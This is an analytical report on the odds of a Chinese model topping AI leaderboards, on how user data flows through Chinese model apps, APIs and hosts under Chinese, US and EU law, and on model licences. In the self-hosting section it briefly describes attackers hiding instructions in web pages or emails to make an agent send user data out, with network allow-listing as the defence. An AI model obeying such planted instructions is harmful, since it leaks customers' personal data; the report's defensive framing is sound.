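No Chinese model has ever led Arena's overall ranking of text models on its own. DeepSeek's R1 came closest when it briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Chinese models haven't led a broad index of test scores either. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and GLM-5.3 tied it at 60 points on 18 August, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). By December the best Chinese model was 12th. A lead lasting months, which would matter most to a company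 choosing a long-term supplier, is less likely than a brief one.

The probability depends on what counts as first place. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard within a year (Air Street Press, *The State of AI 2025*, 2025). The full prediction gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as example leaderboards. The State of AI Report's essay on the forecast, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, excluded wins on narrow subtasks and required a lead in broad ability that survived routine updates to the leaderboard.

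A year later the report counted the prediction as correct because K3 had ranked first on the front-end leaderboard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) concedes that this was a lead on one task, not an overall or lasting one. By the essay's own standard, the prediction failed. The report's nine forecasts for 2027 don't include a Chinese lead.

### Prediction markets

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi can buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12%. Both sites offered a contract on a Chinese model reaching first place on Arena in 2026.

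Polymarket's contract pays if a Chinese company's model has the highest score on the overall text ranking at any time up to 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. A tie with any other model doesn't count, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*. Kalshi's contract requires a Chinese model to rank first before 1 January 2027, and a tie for first counts only if all the tied models are Chinese, according to Solflare's listing of the contract, *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*.

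Both contracts use the ranking without "style control", a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes. Kalshi tells traders to tick a box to remove the adjustment, so visitors see the adjusted ranking first. Scores quoted in news articles may therefore differ by a few points from the ones that decide the contracts.

In late April, prediction market prices implied a 14% chance on Polymarket and a 16% chance on Kalshi that a Chinese model would take first place. The Polymarket figure fell to 9% by 12 May, according to BetaPoly's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, and to 8% by 20 May. The Kalshi figure was 12% on 8 June. All of these prices predate Kimi K3, which cut the gap to first place on Arena to about 20 points, and Google's Gemini 4, which widened it again.

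Only 140 people had traded Polymarket's contract by 20 May. Their 597 transactions totaled about $13,000, or $22 per transaction, so one enthusiast with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price. An earlier Polymarket contract, which expired on 30 June, attracted $250,000, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. It was also easier to win, because a tie for first place was enough.

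Prices this low also tend to overstate the probability. Suppose a trader in June thought the true chance was 5%. The trader could pay 88 cents for a contract that would pay $1 in January if no Chinese model led. The expected profit was about 8% over nearly seven months, before fees, with a small risk of losing the whole 88 cents. Many traders wouldn't bother, so the price stays above 5%.

The comparison with other companies is more informative, because the same distortion affects all of them. On 10 June, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 51% chance of reaching first place in 2026, Meta 28% and xAI 23%, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*. They thought xAI alone was about twice as likely to do so as all the Chinese companies combined.

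People at Chinese labs usually talk about how far behind they are rather than their odds of taking the lead. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 technical report that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. According to CAISI, the benchmark results in the same report imply a smaller lag of about two months. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in January 2026 that the gap with the US might be widening. The size of the lag isn't enough to predict whether or when a Chinese model will take the lead, since that also depends on how fast each side is improving.

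### How large a jump a Chinese lab would need

On CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose from about 800 points in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 1260 in April 2026 with GPT-5.5. That is about 58 points a month. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800, about 200 points more than the previous best Chinese model.

To take the lead, a new Chinese model has to close the existing gap and also cover whatever progress American labs make before it comes out:

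J > G + r × m

Here J is the jump over the previous Chinese best, G is the current gap, r is American progress in points per month, and m is the number of months until the new model's release. To take first place, a Chinese model released the same day as GPT-5.5 would have needed to score more than 460 points above V4-Pro. One released three months later would have needed about 630 (460 + 58 × 3), more than three times V4-Pro's own jump of 200. That jump roughly tripled the odds of solving a given task, and a jump of 630 would multiply them by nearly 40.

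American labs don't make jumps of that size either. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher about two and a half months later. CAISI's other published scores show nothing close to a 460-point jump in one release.

An American pause would also let a Chinese lab take the lead if the pause lasted at least as long as the lag. If all American progress had stopped in April, Chinese labs would have needed three more releases like V4-Pro to catch up, reaching 1000, 1200 and then 1400 points. At the earlier American pace of 58 points a month, catching up would have taken them eight months.

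Without a pause, Chinese labs have to improve faster than American ones for long enough to close the gap. If the lag is L months and Chinese labs improve k times as fast as American ones, the time to catch up is

T = L / (k − 1)

The points cancel out because both sides' progress is measured on the same scale. The table gives the number of months needed:

| Chinese speed relative to American | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 9 months |
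|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 1.25 times | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The evidence on k is mixed. In Epoch AI's record, the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025 with no lasting decline, which suggests that k was close to 1. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag on hacking tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If the midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year, Chinese labs made 14.5 months' worth of American progress in 12 months, so k was about 1.2. At that speed they would need a little over two years from mid-2026 to catch up. It may take longer, because the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has widened since October.

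If the lag were only two or three months, as Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says, Chinese models moving at the same speed would take the lead within about a year. Much of the disagreement about China's prospects is therefore about which tests measure the lag correctly.

### Where the model breaks down

The model treats progress as smooth, but actual progress comes in jumps, so the timing of releases matters a lot. A Chinese model that came out just before a big American release could lead for a few weeks even if k were 1. With a lag of six months, though, a Chinese model could lead only if all three American labs went six months without a significant release.

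It also gives each model a single ability score, while a lab can concentrate on one skill. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, released two months later. If each part of that test counted as a task on CAISI's scale, the gain would be about 260 points, more than double what the American frontier gained overall in a typical two months. Z.ai may have tested under different conditions, so the true gain could be smaller. The two models share a 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so the gain came from post-training alone. By concentrating on one skill, Chinese labs can lead specialised tests long before they can lead a broad index.

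A large jump by one lab can also be mistaken for progress at the Chinese frontier. MiniMax gained 28 points on the Artificial Analysis index between M3 and M4, but it was catching up with other Chinese labs, and M4 only matched K3.1 Pro. Another jump of that size would put MiniMax well ahead of everyone, but it is much harder to gain that much from the front.

The weakest assumption is that the two sides progress independently. Chinese labs learn from American labs by copying their published ideas and distilling their models. If American labs stopped releasing models, Chinese labs would soon have less to learn from and would probably slow down, so the pause would need to last longer than eight months for a Chinese model to take first place.

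### The smaller gap on Arena

A Chinese lead looks much closer on Arena, where the gap is a few dozen points. The Next Web gives the March figures, which come from Stanford's AI Index, and IT之家 the others:

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap | Chinese model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, 1503 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, 1464 | 39 | not given |
| 13–19 July | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1486 | 21 | 9th |
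| 31 August–6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1507 | Kimi K3, 1489 | 18 | 12th |
| 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 | 22nd |

Between March and November, the American and Chinese frontiers each rose 24 points, so the gap between them ended where it started. At that pace of only three points a month, the 39-point Arena gap equals 13 months of American progress. That is longer than CAISI's eight months, even though 39 points is a small difference in score.

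The jump formula gives a similar result. A Chinese model released three months after the November ranking would need to beat K3 by about 48 points (39 + 3 × 3). When K3 came out, it beat the next-best Chinese model on the leaderboard, an Alibaba preview, by 11 points.

Still, Arena is the broad ranking where a Chinese lab has the best chance, because it ranks models by voter preference. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index but is seventh on Arena. Its Arena score of 1503 matches Opus 4.6, which is nine months older. A Chinese lab could therefore win on Arena without having the most capable model. Moonshot hasn't managed this recently. K3.1 Pro scored 1482, slightly below K3, despite its extra post-training.

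The movements of the gap allow a rough estimate of the odds. It changed by 18, 3 and 21 points between the four dates. A random walk, in which the gap is as likely to grow as to shrink, would produce changes of about this size if it typically moved 10 points in one month. The chance that such a walk reaches zero at some point within T months is

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(G / (s × √T))]

where G is the gap today, s is the typical movement in a month, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With G = 39, s = 10 and T = 12, P is about 26%. For the eight months that remained of 2026 in late April, the formula gives 17%, close to the 14% and 16% that traders were quoting. (They couldn't have known s, which comes from what happened later.) For the last weeks of 2026, it gives far less than 1%.

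The 26% is probably too high. Three movements are a very small sample. The formula also assumes the gap has no tendency to grow, although American labs have far more chips and get more help from AI in their research. They also have stronger models that they haven't released.

But two things raise the probability. Several Chinese labs will each get more than one attempt in 2027, and new models start with few votes, so their early scores are noisy. K3's first score had a margin of error of 11 points. With that margin, a model that is really 10 points behind the leader would appear to be ahead about 4% of the time. A brief lead like that would be enough for Polymarket's contract, which counts a lead at any point, and a similar Kalshi contract counts first place on any single day.

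A reasonable guess is that a Chinese model has a 15% chance of holding first place on Arena for at least a day in 2027. The chance that one leads a broad index such as Artificial Analysis's at some point in the year is lower, perhaps 5%, because the best Chinese model is 18 points behind on that index and gained only one point in the six weeks to early December. The chance of holding such a lead for three months is probably 1% or 2%, since three American labs would all have to fail to respond. These estimates are judgements, and a single surprising release could change them.

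### What would change the odds

More chips would raise k, the relative speed of Chinese labs. The US rule on remote data centres, which starts to affect existing customers in February 2027, lowers it, as does the faster pace of research that METR found at Anthropic. If k falls below 1, the lag grows and, on current trends, Chinese labs never catch up. The nine-month lag that Ahmed warned of would be an early sign of this.

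Whether American labs withhold their best models could affect a Chinese model's chance of taking first place as much as anything that happens in China. In CAISI's July tests on ExploitBench, the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points behind the best American model but 19 behind the best one available to the public. If American labs withheld more of their strongest models, a Chinese model could come first on public rankings while the gap between the two countries' best models stayed the same or grew.

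Withholding a model also gains only limited time. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, but they also cite a separate CAISI assessment from that month.

A research breakthrough could produce the very large jump that a Chinese model would need to take first place. If a Chinese lab published its method, as DeepSeek usually does, American labs could copy it and apply it with many more chips, so the lead would probably last weeks or a few months. A lab that kept its method secret could stay ahead for longer, but it would have to give up some of the openness that attracts developers and staff.

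Regulation could raise or lower the chance of a Chinese first place. An American rule that delayed public releases by six months, for example to allow safety tests, would cut the visible gap by about six months. Chinese limits on publishing weights would do less to prevent a Chinese first place, because a model can be ranked without public weights. K3 topped the front-end board more than a week before Moonshot published its weights, and the best Chinese model on Arena in March came from ByteDance, which keeps the weights of its leading models private. Such limits would instead threaten Chinese labs' current lead in open-weight models, since models with private weights don't count.

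## Where users' data goes

A company that wants to build on a Chinese model has to know where its customers' data will go. That depends much more on how the company accesses the model than on the model itself.

Suppose an online shop in Lyon uses an AI assistant for customer service. A customer, Anne Morel, writes to give her new address and say she needs her blood-pressure monitor by Friday. The shop's software adds her order history and sends everything to a model in one prompt, which contains her name, her address and a strong hint about her health.

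### Through a chat app

If an employee pastes Anne's message into DeepSeek's chat app to get a draft reply, the message goes directly to Hangzhou DeepSeek, the company that controls the service, which stores it in China. Under DeepSeek's privacy policy, updated on 10 February 2026, the company may train its models on prompts and share the prompts with the rest of its corporate group. It may also give them to police, public authorities or copyright holders if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. It keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, and longer if it has a legal duty or a business reason. It also tells users not to enter health data.

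Users can switch off training on their data with a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, doubts that European regulators can check whether DeepSeek respects such choices (*DeepSeek and the China data question*).

Moonshot also stores conversations from its Kimi app in mainland China, according to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*. It may train on them after removing identifying details, unless the user opts out through customer support, which can take 30 days. Removing identifying details from free text is hard, since Anne mentions her address and illness in the middle of her sentences. Different rules may apply abroad, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) cover users in mainland China and direct everyone else to a separate site, kimi.ai.

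Outsiders may also gain access to users' data. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets.

### Through a developer's API

The shop's assistant would normally use an API, which comes with a different contract. These are the companies' own commitments, and customers can't easily verify them:

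| API | Who receives the prompt | Where it goes | Training on it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek and affiliates | Not in the API terms | Not in the API terms | Not in the API terms |
| Moonshot | Moonshot | Not on its API help page | No | No lasting storage for training |
| Z.ai | A Singapore company and its affiliates | "Generally" Singapore | Only if the customer agrees | No storage of prompts or answers |
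| Alibaba, Frankfurt | Alibaba Cloud | Stored in Frankfurt, processed in the EU or worldwide | No | Not in the region guide |

DeepSeek's contract is the weakest. Its API terms, last updated in January 2025, make the business using the API responsible for its customers' data, and the privacy policy doesn't cover people who use a product built on the API. The general Terms of Use also apply to developers. In *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, the blogger cncsmonster quotes a clause in those terms that lets DeepSeek use de-identified prompts "to a minimal extent", and notes that the API has no opt-out switch. The blogger advises assuming that DeepSeek does train on API prompts, which is sensible for a company that can't get a written answer.

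According to the addendum to Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company doesn't store API prompts or answers, so it would have little to hand over later. It also promises to tell customers about any binding demand for their data unless the law forbids it. That promise protects them less, because Chinese intelligence law requires secrecy in the cases that would worry them. The word "generally" also leaves room for processing elsewhere. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid American customers from sending health data that US medical privacy law protects.

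Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security* states the company's promise clearly and repeats it several times. But if Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some for training, as Anthropic alleges, it broke that promise. A message like Anne's could also have reached an American company without the shop knowing.

Alibaba gives customers the most control over where their data goes, provided they choose the right settings. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, the shop sends a prompt to a region, such as Frankfurt, which stores it and forwards it to computers within a chosen "scope". Those computers run the model and return the answer to the region, which stores that too. In Frankfurt, the shop can choose an EU scope or a global one. In January, Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026) listed an "International" option that excluded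 mainland China, which implies that "Global" included it. Alibaba said the computers outside the region kept no lasting copy, but it left customers responsible for the legality of sending data across borders.

### Through a third-party host

A host that runs downloaded weights has no technical need to send anything to the Chinese lab. Databricks, an American data company, sells Moonshot's models as a "first party offering", according to its terms for Kimi, so the shop's contract is with Databricks. The shop still has to ask how long the host keeps prompts, whether the host's staff can read them when checking for abuse, and which country the model runs in.

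Data terms can differ between models on the same platform. For Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic's data agreement also applies, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A marketplace such as OpenRouter adds another company that handles the prompt. Using DeepSeek through a Chinese host such as Alibaba avoids DeepSeek's privacy policy, but the data is still within reach of Chinese law.

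### What Chinese law requires

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, says Chinese authorities have "far-reaching access rights" to personal data held by Chinese companies, according to heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. People who make this argument usually cite three laws.

The most famous relevant law is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 28 lets the authorities detain for up to 15 days anyone who obstructs the agencies.

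Under Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law, police and state security agencies can collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after "strict" approval procedures, and organisations must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Article 36 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a French court could struggle to find out what happened to Anne's message.

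The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, is a lot like European privacy law. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, people can ask to see or delete it, and the law covers foreigners whose data a company processes in China. But it gives much less protection against the state. A company doesn't need consent when it has a legal duty to act, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) gives national security and instructions from government authorities as examples. State agencies normally have to notify people whose data they use, but not if that would interfere with their work.

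Lawyers disagree about how broadly the intelligence law applies. In 2018, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote an opinion for Huawei, which Huawei submitted to the US telecoms regulator. The firm argued that the law doesn't allow the state to make companies install backdoors or spy on customers, and doesn't apply to subsidiaries abroad. Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, supports a narrow reading. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because Chinese companies have no independent court to protect them if they refused to cooperate.

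The dispute matters little for data stored in China, which Article 35 of the Data Security Law clearly covers, but a great deal for data on Z.ai's servers in Singapore or Alibaba's in Frankfurt. On Zhong Lun's reading, Chinese agencies have no legal power over the subsidiaries there, while on Clarke's, pressure on the parent company or its staff in China may be enough to get the data.

There is no publicly documented case of Chinese authorities using these laws to get foreign users' prompts from an AI company. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the company would have to keep the request secret. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but gave no public proof. Earlier that year, security researchers found hidden code on DeepSeek's login page that could send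 some login data to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US has barred from its market (Fortune, 2025). They saw no data going to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Both claims deserve some weight, but neither shows that anyone in the Chinese government has read a customer's prompt.

### How American powers compare

Choosing an American host also exposes the shop's data to a foreign government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the server is in France. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was written to let the government compel providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approves the programme's general rules, but not each target.

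Civil courts can also require companies to keep users' data. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The obligation lasted until September.

The two governments' powers on paper are therefore more alike than the public argument suggests, but they differ in what limits them. American companies challenge orders in court and sometimes win, and several publish counts of the requests they receive. These limits didn't satisfy the EU's top court, which struck down the main agreement on data transfers to the US in 2020 because of American surveillance. A replacement has been in place since 2023. China has no such agreement with the EU, and Chinese AI companies don't have a comparable public record of contesting the security services.

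### What a European developer has to do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes the shop the "controller" of Anne's data because the shop decides why and how to use it. A company that processes the data for the shop is a "processor". Article 28 requires a contract in which the processor promises, among other things, to follow the shop's instructions, protect the data and delete or return it at the end. DeepSeek's API terms contain no such promises. The *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) of Qwen Cloud, another Alibaba service, includes them, along with a right to object to new subcontractors.

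Chapter V of the GDPR sets further rules for sending data outside the EU. The easiest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. China has no such decision, but transfers there can still be lawful because Article 46 allows other safeguards. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that the lack of a decision makes transfers to China unlawful. The most common safeguard is standard contractual clauses, a text written by the Commission that both companies sign. Qwen Cloud's addendum includes these clauses automatically.

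Since the 2020 ruling, the exporter has had to do more than sign. It must also check whether the other country's laws would stop the recipient from keeping its promises and, if so, add protections such as encryption. Encryption helps little here, because a model normally needs the unencrypted text to answer. The shop would need to show that Chinese agencies couldn't in practice access Anne's data, or that their powers stay within European limits.

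Storing European users' data outside China doesn't by itself settle whether the data is protected. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could reach European users' data on servers elsewhere and TikTok hadn't shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. A company that uses Alibaba's EU scope should therefore ask whether engineers in China can log in to the system, and get the list of subcontractors. Alibaba does have some outside scrutiny, since EU Cloud CoC (2026) lists Model Studio among the services in its report on Alibaba's compliance with a European code of conduct for cloud companies.

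Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted contracts in which American developers give Chinese-owned suppliers access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to account numbers. Companies above it must meet federal security requirements. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *DeepSeek* (2025), also advises companies to check that letting the lab reuse prompts doesn't break their own confidentiality promises.

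### What regulators found about DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, within 72 hours of DeepSeek's rise to fame, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, declared the company's data processing unlawful and ordered it to stop handling the data of people in Italy immediately. DeepSeek had argued that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* calls the limit "definitive", although the authority imposed it as an urgent measure while its investigation continued. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis. A separate Italian case ended in January 2026, when the competition authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to warn users about the model's mistakes (PYMNTS, *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments*, 2026).

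DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, and in April the country's privacy regulator announced that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Some of it, including the text of prompts, had gone to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek admitted its failures, blocked those transfers and added a way to opt out of training. The app was back in stores within about ten weeks. The regulator's finding is the best-documented one against DeepSeek.

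In May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Both companies had to review the report but were free to reject it, and both did.

Christakis thinks the Berlin case rests on the wrong rule. European regulators' own guidelines set three conditions for a "transfer" under Chapter V:

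- the exporter is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question
- the exporter sends or opens the data to another controller or processor
- that recipient is outside the EU

When Anne types into DeepSeek's app, there is no exporter, because she gives her data directly to a Chinese company. The guidelines give a nearly identical case as an example of when Chapter V of the GDPR doesn't apply. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including a legal basis and adequate security. The Cross-Border Data Forum, summarising Christakis's argument, also asks whether Apple and Google should be judging privacy disputes.

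This defence doesn't help the shop. When its software sends Anne's message to DeepSeek's API, the shop is the exporter and DeepSeek the recipient, so all three conditions hold and Chapter V applies in full. The shop is also much easier to punish, because a shop in Lyon can't ignore a French fine the way a company in Hangzhou with no European office can. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces investigations in 13 European jurisdictions, yet DeepSeek's downloads grew 960% while regulators were most active.

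### What self-hosting solves

If the shop runs the weights on its own machine, Anne's message never reaches the lab, so the lab can't train on it or be forced under Chinese law to hand it over. The weights can't send data by themselves. If the machine is in the EU and belongs to a European company, the shop also avoids Chapter V. If the shop rents the machine from an American cloud company, that company is still a processor and is still subject to US powers.

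The remaining leaks come from the software around the model. vLLM, the free program that DeepSeek suggests for running its models, sends its developers usage statistics by default, such as the type of chip and the model's design. These don't include prompts, and a setting turns them off. Monitoring and debugging tools are a bigger risk, because they often record whole conversations and some send them to the tool maker's cloud. A company that hosts its own model can therefore still send every prompt abroad.

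An agent with internet access can also send users' data out. If the assistant searches the web about a delivery problem, it may include Anne's name and street in the search, and the search company receives them. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email to make the agent send data out. This risk depends on how well the model resists such tricks. The usual defence is to block all outgoing connections from the server except those to a short list of addresses the assistant needs. This works whichever component tries to send the data, but it can't stop leaks through an address on the list.

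The GDPR also still applies inside the shop. The shop has to decide how long to keep the logs, limit who can read them, and find Anne's messages if she asks for a copy or wants them deleted. Deleting them from a database is simple, but if the shop has fine-tuned its model on old conversations, some of her details may be in the weights. The only sure way to remove them is to fine-tune the original model again without her data.

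## Licences, disputed origins and the integrity of model files

A company that hosts a model itself keeps its customers' messages away from the lab but becomes responsible for the model file. It can read the licence and, with some work, confirm that the file is the one the lab published. It usually can't find out what the lab trained the model on, which causes most of the legal uncertainty.

### What labs disclose about training

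Chinese labs publish a lot about how their models work and little about the data used to train them. MiniMax's technical report on M3 describes the model's attention method in detail, including a 28.4-fold cut in attention compute per token on a 109-billion-parameter test model reading a million tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. The model card that Alibaba publishes with the weights of the open version of Qwen3.8-Max lists 92 layers and 512 experts, but its only description of training is "Pre-training & Post-training". *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data, methods and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed.

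Some labs disclose how much data they trained on and how they prepared it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot's report on the earlier K2 says the lab used a language model to reword good documents, which gave it more training text. A developer can learn from this that K2 saw synthetic data, but not which websites or books the original documents came from. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. That may explain weak results on security work, but outsiders can't check what Moonshot removed.

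Even a candid lab may not know everything in its model's training data. During peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had absorbed AI-written text from the web. A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because many web pages contain text in which those models introduce themselves.

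European law should improve matters. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data, including which other models produced it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. A European buyer should ask for the summary, because a lab that can't produce one may be breaking the law.

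The Act excuses open-source models from some other paperwork, such as technical information for companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify for this exemption because of its licence, according to Constantin (2026) in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*. The Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open source if some commercial users need separate permission. If the model doesn't qualify, buyers might benefit, since Alibaba would owe them more documentation.

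### Licences on the current models

Until 2025, developers could mostly assume that a Chinese open-weight model was free for any use. That still holds for DeepSeek and Z.ai, but other labs now charge or restrict large commercial users. The table draws on the licence texts in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* and MiniMax's M3 repository, and on a comparison by 周一笑 (2026), in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*:

| Model | Licence | What a commercial user has to do |
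|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Qwen3.8-Max (open weights) | Alibaba's own | Get a separate licence to sell model access or an "AI work assistant", once group revenue passes $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Get a separate licence for either of those businesses, at any size |
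| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sign an agreement if the group sells model access and its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months; show the name "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Show "Built with MiniMax M3" and send a notice; get written permission once the product earns over $20 million a year |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | Get written permission for any commercial use |

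A start-up that sells a coding assistant and earns $1.5 million a month would only need to include the notice if it built on DeepSeek V4-Pro. On M3, it would need the label and the one-time email, and also MiniMax's permission once it passed $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million a month. On K3, it wouldn't have to display the name until it earned $20 million a month. Moonshot's restriction on selling "Model as a Service" wouldn't apply, because it excludes finished products that merely contain the model. Under Qwen3.8-Max's licence, a coding assistant counts as an AI work assistant. Alibaba gives its own coding product, Qoder, as an example, and 周 reads the clause as a way to stop free riders from competing with it.

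If the start-up lets customers send their own prompts to K3 through an API, it becomes a model service, and the limit falls from $20 million a month to $20 million a year. If a large company buys the start-up, the parent's revenue also counts under Moonshot's and Alibaba's licences, whereas MiniMax counts only the revenue of the product itself. Moonshot's clause applies if any affiliate runs a model service, and it then covers "any commercial purpose". Read literally, it would require a small retailer owned by a cloud company to get Moonshot's agreement to put K3 in its customer service chat, even if the cloud business never used K3.

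Moonshot's Kimi licence makes internal use free. Alibaba's licence does too, according to eWEEK's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Moonshot defines internal use as use where no third party receives the model's outputs, so a bank that summarises its own documents qualifies, but an online shop's customer assistant doesn't.

Several terms in these licences are unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list whether the attribution clause in the K2 licence would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset for another model, and how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. K3's licence keeps the same user threshold without settling how to count users under sublicences. A user in a Hugging Face discussion complained that, on a strict reading of M3's licence, almost everything needs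 permission and the label. It is also unclear whether a shop whose chatbot runs on M3 should count the chatbot's revenue, which is zero, or the shop's.

Compliance software can miss these clauses. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in a database for automated licence checks, puts K2's licence in the category "Permissive", so a company that approves everything in that category would not see the attribution rule. Somebody has to read the licence for each version, because the labs change terms quickly. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded that Moonshot called K2's licence "modified MIT". Moonshot dropped that name when it tightened the terms for K3, and K3.1 Pro has a different licence again. Within two months, MiniMax went from banning unauthorised commercial use in M2.7 to allowing most of it in M3. New terms don't normally apply to a version that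 a company has already downloaded under MIT, so the company should keep a dated copy of the licence with the weights.

Buying from a host moves some of these duties to the host. The blog Interconnected called K3's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has sought up to 30% of hosts' revenue from K3, according to Reuters reports that 周 cites. That may be why most of the seven providers that Willison found on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot. In return, customers of a "certified inference partner" don't have to display the name or sign anything, so a buyer should ask whether its host is certified. A host's terms can also be stricter than the lab's. NVIDIA's trial service *MiniMax-M3* allows only non-commercial use, whatever MiniMax permits.

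### Cursor and other undisclosed bases

Some companies use a Chinese model without knowing it, because their supplier built on one. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a popular code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. After users found references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. Composer 2.5, released in May, uses the same base.

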